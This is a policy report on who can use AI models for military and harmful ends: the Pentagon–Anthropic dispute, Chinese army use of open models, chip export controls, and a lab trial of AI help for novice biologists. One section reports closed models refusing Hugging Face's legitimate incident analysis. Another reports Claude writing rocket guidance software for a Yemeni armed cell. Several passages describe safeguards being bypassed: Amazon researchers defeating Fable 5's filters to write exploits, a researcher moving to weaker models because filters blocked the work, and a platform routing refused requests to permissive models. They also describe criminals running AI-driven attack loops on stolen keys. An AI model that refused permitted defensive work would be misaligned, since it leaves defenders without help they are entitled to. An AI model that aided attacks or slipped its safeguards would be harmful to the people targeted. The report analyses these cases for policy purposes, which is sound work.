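Voters can remove a president, and Congress can defund or ban a programme, but nobody elected Dario Amodei. A general who plans an operation around a model also needs to know that it will work during the operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from a think tank close to the Trump administration, argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But it said Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. The argument would apply equally to a company with different politics. People who liked Anthropic's two bans might object if another developer refused to support Ukraine.

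Amodei accepted much of this. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. Refusing to sell a model for a particular use would amount to a veto only if every capable developer refused, since otherwise the Pentagon could buy from another. That is presumably why Hegseth wanted his clause in every contract.

Developers know how their models fail, so they have a good claim to be heard on reliability, but a weaker claim to the final word, since the Pentagon can run its own tests. Surveillance is the harder case. "Lawful" is a reassuring standard when legislators have considered the use, but American legislators wrote the rules on data the government buys before machines could read all of it. Mass surveillance also used to need many people, some of whom might object or leak. A model that does their work removes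 that check, and a developer's refusal could replace a little of it.

But a contract is a weak substitute if the developer can't monitor compliance. It would mainly give officials who were already uneasy something to cite. A new law against the practice would do far more and also bind suppliers that never objected.

### What the Chinese army has done with open models

China's armed forces have had less need to negotiate, because Chinese developers publish strong models. The first well-known case, however, used an American model. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a June 2024 paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the army's leading research body. They had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to make ChatBIT, which they intended for gathering intelligence and supporting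 operational decisions.

Meta's licence banned military use, and the company said the researchers had no authorisation. A few days later it opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors.

ChatBIT shows that army researchers were willing and able to adapt a downloaded model. It shows little about military power because the base model was small and already old, the researchers didn't properly explain how they had measured its performance, and there was no evidence that any unit used it.

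Since early 2025 the records have mostly concerned DeepSeek. That June, Recorded Future, an American threat intelligence company, concluded that the Chinese army had adopted DeepSeek's models quickly and was probably adapting several others for intelligence work, including Alibaba's Qwen. The same month, an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the army and the defence industry, and that the company was willingly helping both. Reuters could not verify this.

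Reuters then searched research papers, patents and tenders itself. In October 2025 it reported finding a dozen tenders from army bodies that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds.

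A tender is better evidence than a research paper because the buyer intends to spend money. But it doesn't show that the product was delivered, that it works, or that it does anything more military than summarising documents. Chinese suppliers also had a commercial reason to attach DeepSeek's name to their products in 2025. The two counts probably differ so much because the official included the defence industry and Reuters counted only army bodies. Neither count would include secret programmes, so the records could as easily understate the army's use as exaggerate it.

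None of this shows that DeepSeek or Alibaba gave the army anything special. The army can use their published weights without their help, and perhaps without their knowledge. It may sometimes use hosted models too. Anthropic thinks that one of the Moonshot customers whose requests ended up at Claude was probably connected to the army. These records come from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show what the army is doing with GLM-5.3, which any army engineer has been able to download since August 2026.

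### Powers to compel a developer

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence and to put them ahead of other work. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic but didn't, so no court has decided what the government can make an AI company do under the Act.

Much would depend on what the government ordered. It could tell a developer to supply an existing model without a usage policy, which would change only the contract terms. Ordering the developer to hand over the weights would go further. Ordering it to train a new version that doesn't refuse would go further still, because its engineers would have to make a product the company doesn't sell. Courts would probably accept the first order most readily.

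The government can also pressure a developer without ordering it to do anything. It can exclude a company from defence contracts, and under the D.C. Circuit's ruling it can do so because of limits the company built into its model. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that a tool traditionally aimed at hostile suppliers can now be used against domestic companies. The government can also stop a developer's foreign sales, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June. Both measures hurt the company without giving the government a model, so they work mainly as threats.

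China's government has broader powers on paper. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work, and the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the authorities requisition civilian resources once the state orders a mobilisation. Foreign lawyers disagree about how much the intelligence law can force a company to do. The wording may not matter much, because a Chinese developer also depends on the government for licences, chips and contracts, and no Chinese AI company is known to have challenged the military in court as Anthropic challenged the Pentagon.

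The Chinese government has had little reason to use these powers while the best Chinese models were free to download. If Chinese developers withhold more of their best models, it can still ask for the weights and, unlike foreign governments, will very probably get them.

Even a government that obtains the weights by force gets only the best model of that month. Within a year it would need the next one, which would require the same engineers to keep working, and to work honestly. The Pentagon's lawyers eventually made a similar point, saying they feared what Anthropic might put into the next Claude rather than the copy they already had.

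## Criminals, armed groups and lone actors

When Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August 2026, a defence ministry and a ransomware gang could start downloading them at the same time. Non-state actors can get a public model as soon as states can, but they can do less with it, and how much less depends on the kind of harm.

### From a state campaign to a single hacktivist

Anthropic's reports on the misuse of its Claude models give a rough measure of how far lone actors lag behind states in using AI for cyberattacks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Roughly six to eight months later, in the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist was also using AI agents to attack many organisations at once.

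The hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. According to Anthropic, the hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, in some cases through a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys to Claude. The hacktivist then combined the stolen data with older leaks, tens of millions of rows in all, and built dark-web sites where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement.

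Criminals worked in a similar way. A suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another break-in, the attackers used one stolen login token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

Even six to eight months may be an overestimate, because the dates are when Anthropic noticed the activity. Criminals may not have lagged states at all. The Day After AI's *Anthropic Report Highlights AI Misuse in Cyber Extortion, Fraud and Ransomware* summarises an August 2025 report describing criminals' use of Claude for extortion earlier that year, before Anthropic detected the Chinese campaign.

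Anthropic probably goes too far in concluding that intent, rather than sophistication, is now the main difference between state and non-state attackers. A competent intelligence service would keep its most sensitive work off an American company's servers, so Anthropic may be comparing the criminals' best work with lesser work by states. The attackers also differed in patience. A Russian espionage group compromised companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular guests, especially people connected with Ukraine, while the criminals mostly took whatever their scans turned up. One of the criminals also exposed the address of his own server. A model can supply labour and technical knowledge, but an attacker still has to choose targets, turn stolen data into money and avoid arrest.

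### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed evidence on an armed group comes from Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, who held 57 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, they said the group used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, and that both of its factions had set up AI units.

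They had help from trainers in the wider Islamic State network, who taught senior members using a projector and supplied laptops, accounts and paid subscriptions. Dnews' *«Απλώς ρώτα το Grok»* describes one unit of 23 people who worked in a solar-powered workspace and answered commanders' questions. The units included engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers, so the people questioning the chatbots could often judge the answers.

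The former members said AI had helped them plan attacks, maintain weapons and make stronger explosives. After a trench around a military base stopped one assault, the group asked AI how to make motorcycles jump it. *Boko Haram Uses AI to Make Bombs, Plot Operations* (Aleke, 2026) reports that the group's mechanics modified the motorcycles and its fighters practised. "Trial-and-error can kill you," one former commander told Juelich. "AI gives you accuracy." Some were open to using mass-casualty weapons, but HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that the group's use of AI remained conventional.

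These are former fighters' own accounts, and nobody can compare them with what the group would have managed without chatbots. The evidence is also old, though the reported interview dates differ. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates the interviews mostly to 2023 and 2024, and Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, which fits the later dates better. On either dating, they were describing much weaker models than those of December 2026.

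Lone attackers have mostly used chatbots for ordinary help. A 16-year-old who stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 had written his manifesto with ChatGPT. In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, says chatbots now give some lone actors the support they used to get from organisers in conflict zones. But he doesn't think chatbots have replaced people.

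CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the overall effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". That fits these cases, because Boko Haram mostly got better at things it already did.

### The open-weight cases are missing

Nearly all of this misuse involved closed models. This is weaker evidence of attackers' preferences than it seems, because closed models produce records of their use, while downloaded models such as GLM-5.3 don't, so nobody can produce comparable figures for them. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them had used AI for malware and similar tools.

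The clearest case of a self-hosted model in Anthropic's September 2026 report involves a Chinese defence researcher with apparent links to the army's Academy of Military Sciences. The researcher was building software to plan attacks on air defences and connected it to a model running on an internal network. Anthropic learned of this only because the researcher was also using Claude.

The Boko Haram interviews are a partial check on this bias, because they don't depend on any developer's records. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that they too point to mostly closed models. The group seems to have used even DeepSeek and Meta AI through hosted chatbots. But a group had less to gain from a downloaded model in 2024 than it would now.

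Criminals also have good reasons to stay with closed models while they can. A stolen key gives them a better model than they could download, at somebody else's expense, and their traffic appears under the owner's name. After stealing keys from an AI vendor, one Russian-speaking criminal used the same approach against about thirty AI companies in four days, in a failed attempt to get an unreleased Claude model.

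More such people will presumably move to open-weight models if developers get better at catching them. Reported cases would then fall even if misuse stayed the same, so a drop in 2027 wouldn't by itself mean there was less misuse.

### Who wanted help with dangerous biology

Anthropic's September report also describes five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. All five involved working scientists, and at least four had links to state institutions or state-funded programmes, so none looks like the work of a lone terrorist. The scientists' research concerned dangerous viruses and toxins, and could also have led to vaccines or medicines. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it does not treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat.

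These scientists were already trained, and several apparently had access to laboratories. They mostly wanted help with planning, data analysis and writing. One user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour.

Safeguards had some effect. One researcher spent weeks working with two of Anthropic's weakest models because the filters on the stronger ones blocked the work. In another case, a platform serving dozens of researchers used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the platform's operator, who was back within days. A filter on one model is therefore most useful when no more permissive model is as good.

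Less capable people also ask AI models for help with biological weapons. Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* mentions Google's report that somebody had asked Gemini for a complete guide to making them. Anthropic regards asking so openly as a sign that the person isn't very sophisticated. A downloaded model without refusals would answer that person, but it's unclear how much the answer would help.

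### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants had to work out for themselves how to do five harmless tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

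Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use only the internet, and the other group of 77 could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The people judging the results didn't know who had used AI. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

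| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Rates the researchers had planned for, core tasks | 40.4% | 18.8% |

So few people finished that the main result is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet-only rate of 6.6% is right, the true rate with AI could be anywhere from under 2% to about 17%. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 helped hugely, but it doesn't show that they gave no help.

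There are signs that AI helped a little. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and its members who grew cells successfully did so about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

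The usual explanation for such results is that novices lack tacit knowledge. A novice may have correct instructions and still contaminate the sample or fail to notice that the cells look unhealthy. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos show the hand movements.

But the trial is an imperfect test of this explanation. Growing cells depends heavily on manual skill, and more than half the novices managed it even without AI. They did much worse at assembling DNA, where the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. A better model may not make these errors of knowledge. AI could therefore remove some of the obstacles in this trial without improving anyone's manual skill.

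The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, and its failure is a similar warning. The sect had a laboratory and spent heavily, but the anthrax it grew came from a harmless vaccine strain. A competent adviser could have pointed out that mistake, so part of what the sect lacked was knowledge that somebody could have written down.

The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the steps into one project. These extra tasks would make a lone actor do worse than the participants. A trained biologist would do better than they did, and a novice with a model from late 2026 might too.

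Anthropic says its tests of 2025 models clearly showed that they could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give that assurance for its current models. The company has an interest in looking careful, and its statement expresses uncertainty rather than measuring what people can do in a laboratory. Still, for forecasts to 2029, the trial is best treated as a baseline that is already more than a year old.

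### Fast failures and slow ones

A model can do much of the work of a cyberattack itself, because everything it needs is on a computer. It can write an exploit and run it against a copy of the target program, and the test shows within seconds or minutes whether the exploit worked. A failed attempt uses little computing power and can go unnoticed.

Anthropic describes Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who ran such a loop around the clock. One of their workflows, aimed at network equipment, produced more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in a month. In the laboratory trial, most participants did not finish the sequence even once in eight weeks. An attacker who fails 99 times out of 100 can still succeed overnight in software, but in biology that many attempts could take years and use a lot of material.

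Conventional weapons fall in between. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human engineers to write guidance software for rockets. The cell could simulate flights on a computer, but eventually it had to launch a rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Within hours, its members were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Claude could answer at once, but the next test needed another rocket. The cell had also built simulation software that runs offline without Claude, so banning its accounts didn't take away everything it had gained.

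### What each could add to a downloaded model

The last two columns of this table are judgements, because no one has tested what such groups can do with the open-weight models of late 2026.

| | Means | Could add to the model | Would probably still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone actor | A home computer or rented server, stolen keys, spare time | Free attack software and altered copies made by others | Laboratory skill, money, anyone to catch mistakes |
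| Criminal group | Several programmers, rented servers, income from extortion | Stolen logins and data, its own attack tools, perhaps further cyber training | Biologists, and a motive to use them |
| Armed group | Laptops, subscriptions, fighters, territory, weapons specialists | Practical experience and room to test | Machine-learning engineers, large servers, a good laboratory |
| Small state | A budget, its own servers, universities, a security service | Specialist data, further training, trained scientists | Frontier-scale computing, and perhaps top AI researchers |

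The difference in money between criminals and small states is smaller than one might expect. The Russian-speaking criminal who attacked AI companies had earlier sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for one victim's data. That is close to the few million dollars that OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker could spend on computing to add dangerous skills to gpt-oss. But a gang would also need people who know how to train models, and those people can earn a good living legally. The gang has little reason to hire them while it can still break into systems using stolen passwords and unpatched software.

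A lone actor can't do that training either, but may not need to, because publicly available agent software already automates the steps of a cyberattack. Anthropic found several groups using it. Much less can be shared this way in biology, because hands-on skill takes practice and can't be downloaded.

The small state's main advantage is that it can legally bring together the people and equipment it needs. It can order materials for a public health laboratory and employ trained virologists without arousing much suspicion. A terrorist group would have to recruit such people secretly or train its own. If both have the same downloaded model, non-state actors may therefore trail states by months at most in common kinds of cyberattack, but by years in biology. Most lone actors may never catch up in biology unless machines also take over the laboratory work.

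## United States controls on chips, weights and access, 2025 to 2026

A government can try to slow the spread of AI models without safeguards by restricting the chips used to train and run them, their weights, or customers' access to hosted models. The United States has tried all three since January 2025, and has withdrawn or rewritten most of these restrictions.

### Chip rules, tightened and loosened

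The most ambitious scheme was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last week in office in January 2025. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including South Korea and Taiwan, could buy advanced AI chips with few limits. China, Russia and about twenty other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Each remaining country, including Switzerland, Singapore, the UAE and Ukraine, would have had a quota through 2027, normally about 50,000 of the best chips of the time.

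Such a quota would have stopped few national model programmes and would mainly have limited very large data centres. It is more than four times what the Swiss supercomputer Alps has, and about twice what a 90-day, $100 million training run would need.

In May 2025, days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it, saying that the rule "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The formal withdrawal came only in November 2026, in a regulation which notes that the rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

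In January 2026 the Commerce Department also relaxed its policy on China. It began judging licence applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, rather than presuming it would refuse them, according to Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). Eight H200s are enough to run GLM-5.3.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips without licences between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, more than the Swiss team used to train Apertus. A bigger case may follow. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and the possibility that some of those chips went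 to China. If a tenth of them did, they would be worth about seven times as much as the chips in the smuggling case.

A Chinese company could also rent chips in another country without moving any hardware. The November 2026 regulation is meant to stop this. A supplier now needs a licence to ship chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the centre will give companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country more computing power than about 750 H100 or H200 chips provide. This threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones.

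With 750 chips, a Chinese developer could still repeat the main Apertus training run in about eleven months, or run more than 90 copies of GLM-5.3 at once. The regulation will therefore hinder the training of frontier models much more than the use of finished ones. It took effect on 19 November, too recently to have affected any existing model.

The same regulation requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Commerce Department sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. Several of these countries have their own language models. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, so Singapore's developers could keep renting computing power from Amazon, as they did for SEA-LION. A government in one of these countries will find it harder to buy its own machines to use without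 an American company observing.

Congress may go further. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a proposed Senate amendment to the annual defence bill that would ban exports of some of the most powerful chips to China. The version the House passed had no comparable provision. A separate bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would give Congress 30 days to block certain licences. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January.

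### How many months did the chip controls buy?

Nobody can observe a China without chip controls, so any estimate of their effect depends on a guess about how many chips its developers would otherwise have. In 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15%, according to figures from Epoch AI that Gomes cites. That is a ratio of five to one. Suppose that without controls it would have been two to one. By the formula used earlier for a follower's lag, the controls then account for

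$$\frac{\log 5 - \log 2}{\log r}$$

years of delay, where $r$ is the factor by which the cost of a given ability falls each year. With $r$ at 3 this comes to ten months, and with $r$ at 60 to just under three.

The upper figure is probably too high. Government and independent testers estimated the whole gap between leading American and Chinese models at roughly four to eight months in 2026, and the controls can't account for more than that unless Chinese developers would otherwise have been ahead. A few months seems the most reasonable guess, but it is rough because national totals include chips used for other work and the two-to-one ratio is only an assumption.

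Gomes argues, citing DeepSeek's R1, that export controls alone can't prevent very capable models from appearing. This is true, but some supporters of the controls have a different aim. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in July 2026 that without American chips China could not build more powerful models than the United States. Export controls can stop China from overtaking the United States even if they don't stop it from matching the previous winter's models.

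The chip controls affect most other governments mainly through their effect on China. A ministry in Africa or Latin America that downloads Chinese models has to wait for Chinese developers to finish them. If the controls delay Z.ai by three months, everyone waiting for its models gets them three months later.

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that the November regulation and American developers' defences against copying are closing off methods that Chinese companies have long relied on. If so, the gap should widen during 2027.

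### Published weights and the July letter

The AI Diffusion Rule would also have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, but not published weights. American export rules generally don't cover software that its makers have already made widely available, an exception that Harvard Law Review connects to the constitutional protection of free access to information. The Commerce Department also judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks at the time. The rule would also have exempted closed models less capable than the best published one, since controlling their export would achieve little when anyone could download a better model.

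When the administration dropped the rule, it also dropped the new category for model weights. The United States export control list therefore has no entry written specifically for frontier model weights.

In July 2026, after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, the Trump administration considered measures against open-weight models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese weights.

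NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and others responded with a letter published on 24 July. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026) counted 77 signatories, and by 3 August there were more than 270, though Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend although they mostly sell closed models.

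Much of the letter makes the business case that open weights lower costs, increase competition and free customers from depending on one supplier. On security, the signatories argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They concede that modified copies are hard to trace. The signatories have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that people run open models on and Microsoft rents out computers.

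Amodei replied on 27 July. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese weights would do nothing to prevent misuse, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It wouldn't stop a foreign army either, and the most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military.

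Amodei also wanted to keep chips from China, act against large-scale distillation, and make all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, pass safety tests before release. All three measures would also help Anthropic commercially, or at least hurt it less than its rivals. The testing proposal would matter most for the spread of models without safeguards, because it could stop a dangerous model before anyone had a copy. But he admits it would have to be global and include China, so an American law alone would do little about the next GLM model.

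Amodei disagreed with the letter about who gains from broad access. He expected biology to favour attackers, because a capable model might soon help someone make a pandemic virus, while defending against one takes years even if everything goes well. He wanted to settle the question with tests rather than assumptions. That is sensible, but testing a model measures only what it can do, not how fast hospitals can distribute a vaccine.

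The letter's supporters have a good recent example from cybersecurity. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, and Hugging Face's staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. According to Commey, they first tried leading closed models, which refused because the requests contained real attack commands and exploit code. They finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept stolen credentials and other sensitive material inside the company. Hugging Face did not name the models that refused, but CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable.

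This case shows that safeguards can delay a defender in an emergency and that a downloaded model can help. But it is one case, reported by Hugging Face, which hosts open models as its business and signed the letter. Nobody has compared how long the analysis would have taken with other tools. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a tested self-hosted model in reserve. A developer could also meet the need without publishing anything, by giving approved emergency teams a private copy or a mode that doesn't refuse.

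### Whom does withholding delay?

Commey models the dispute mathematically, with three groups: capable attackers such as state services and organised criminals, opportunists who use whatever is freely available, and a large, scattered population of defenders. A developer that already has a dual-use AI model can keep it under control, give it to selected defenders first and publish it later, publish it with safeguards, or publish it almost without restrictions.

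If the developer withholds the model, capable attackers and defenders each look for a substitute. They might steal one, distil one, build one or wait for a rival to publish. In the model, group $i$ finds a substitute at a constant rate $\lambda_i$ per year, so its average wait is $1/\lambda_i$ years. The chance that it still has nothing after $t$ years is

$$e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

This is also how much a release would add to the group's chance of having the ability by then, because after a release everybody has it. This implies the main result, that withholding gives capable attackers more time with the ability than defenders have exactly when the attackers' rate of finding substitutes, $\lambda_S$, is higher than the defenders' rate, $\lambda_D$.

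The table works this out for one year, first with Commey's baseline values and then with an example in which attackers are slow.

| | Average wait for a substitute | Have one after a year of withholding | Added by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable attackers, baseline | 13 months | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders, baseline | 17 months | 50% | 50 points |
| Capable attackers, slow | 5 years | 18% | 82 points |
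| Defenders, fast | 8 months | 78% | 22 points |

In the baseline, withholding hinders defenders more than attackers. In the other case, it hinders attackers more, as its supporters intend, because the developer's release would have helped attackers almost four times as much as defenders.

Even if attackers can get the ability faster, release isn't necessarily the better choice, because the ability may be more useful for attack than for defence. With the baseline rates over one year, a release adds more to defenders than to attackers only if the ability is at least 78% as useful to defenders as to attackers. Amodei argues, in effect, that the true figure for biology is far lower. Opportunists also gain nearly the full benefit of a release, since they have hardly any other way to get the ability. Safeguards that an expert can remove may still deter some opportunists, so publishing with safeguards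 and publishing without them are modelled as different policies.

Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was the best option in 44% of them. Giving defenders a head start was best in 31%, keeping control in 18%, and publishing almost without restrictions in 7%. These percentages are not the probabilities that each option is best. When Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, the share for keeping control rose to 32%, so the outcome depends heavily on numbers nobody has measured.

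The model also assumes, too simply for these cases, that a group either has an adequate substitute or has none, and that the two groups' waits are independent. But GLM-5.3 reached attackers and defenders on the same day. If most substitutes arrive as public downloads, $\lambda_S$ and $\lambda_D$ are nearly equal, and withholding favours neither side by much, except where a state can steal a model or order one from a domestic developer.

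A ban on American companies using Chinese weights would slow defenders but not foreign attackers. By Commey's reasoning, that is about the worst kind of restriction, and the letter's signatories and Amodei agree on this point.

The model also offers a way to judge Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview. A head start is useful only if defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the model, or an equal one, becomes public. For a head start of $\tau$ years and defenders who deploy at rate $\mu$, the chance of this is

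$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right)$$

The selected defenders had a head start of about 143 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out. If defenders need about five months on average, as the baseline rates assume, that head start has a 54% chance of succeeding. If defenders needed two years and attackers three months, even a full year's head start would succeed only 11% of the time. So the length of the restriction matters less than how fast the recipients repair their systems, and few of them publish their repair times.

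### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The US government can cut off access to a hosted model much faster than it can cut off chips. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for all customers. The order barred every foreign national from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, and gave the company about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

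Researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying the directive's standard to every developer would stop nearly all new frontier releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

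The legal basis was weak. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The department cited a provision on military intelligence users in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela, although the order applied to Canadians and Japanese too. It also cited its power under the Export Control Reform Act to set interim controls on emerging technology.

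Using a hosted model may not be an export, according to the Harvard Law Review. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the technology is "released". Claude customers see the model's answers but never receive its weights or code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release. The department might respond that customers can copy a model's abilities by distillation. But the rules on releases to foreigners in the country exclude software in machine-readable form, even though people can, with effort, reconstruct the original code from it.

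A legal technology company sued on 23 June. A week later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the order, which removed much of the pressure for a court to decide the question. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. It also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he set no criteria for deciding whether either had happened.

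The order did almost nothing to keep dangerous abilities from others. It lasted 18 days and covered a model with unusually strong safeguards, while other models could do what had alarmed the government. In the same month, Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which nobody can switch off. The order also cut off the defenders who had been using Mythos 5.

It did give the government more influence over its own developers. Anthropic agreed to let officials test its frontier models before release, and OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers after a government request. An executive order of 2 June had explicitly disclaimed mandatory licensing of AI models, but the law firm Spencer Fane concludes that a voluntary scheme backed by the threat of such letters is coercive in practice. The scheme can delay the public release of an American model by weeks, but it has no power over a developer in Beijing.

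### Action against distillation, and Beijing's draft rules

The US government has threatened more action against distillation than it has taken. The strongest measure under discussion is adding the Chinese developers to the Entity List, which would require anyone sending them American technology to get a licence. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had not listed anyone for distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on it.

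The Entity List's record gives little reason to expect it to keep models from spreading. The Commerce Department added Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military. Nineteen months later the company released GLM-5.3. A listing makes chips and American services harder to get, but it doesn't stop a company from publishing a model or foreigners from downloading it.

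In Congress, House bill 8283 targets foreign companies that copy American models. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging lawmakers to pass it on 15 November. Two representatives introduced a milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, on 22 October. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, it would have a federal standards agency work with companies to define distillation attacks and write voluntary guidance on preventing them. As of December 2026, both bills have little time left, because they lapse if they haven't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027. So far, American developers' own technical defences have done more against copying than the law has.

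China rejected the accusations in September and promised "countermeasures" if the United States used them as a pretext to contain its AI industry, as Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports. On 16 October China proposed its own export controls, though nothing shows that these were the countermeasures it meant.

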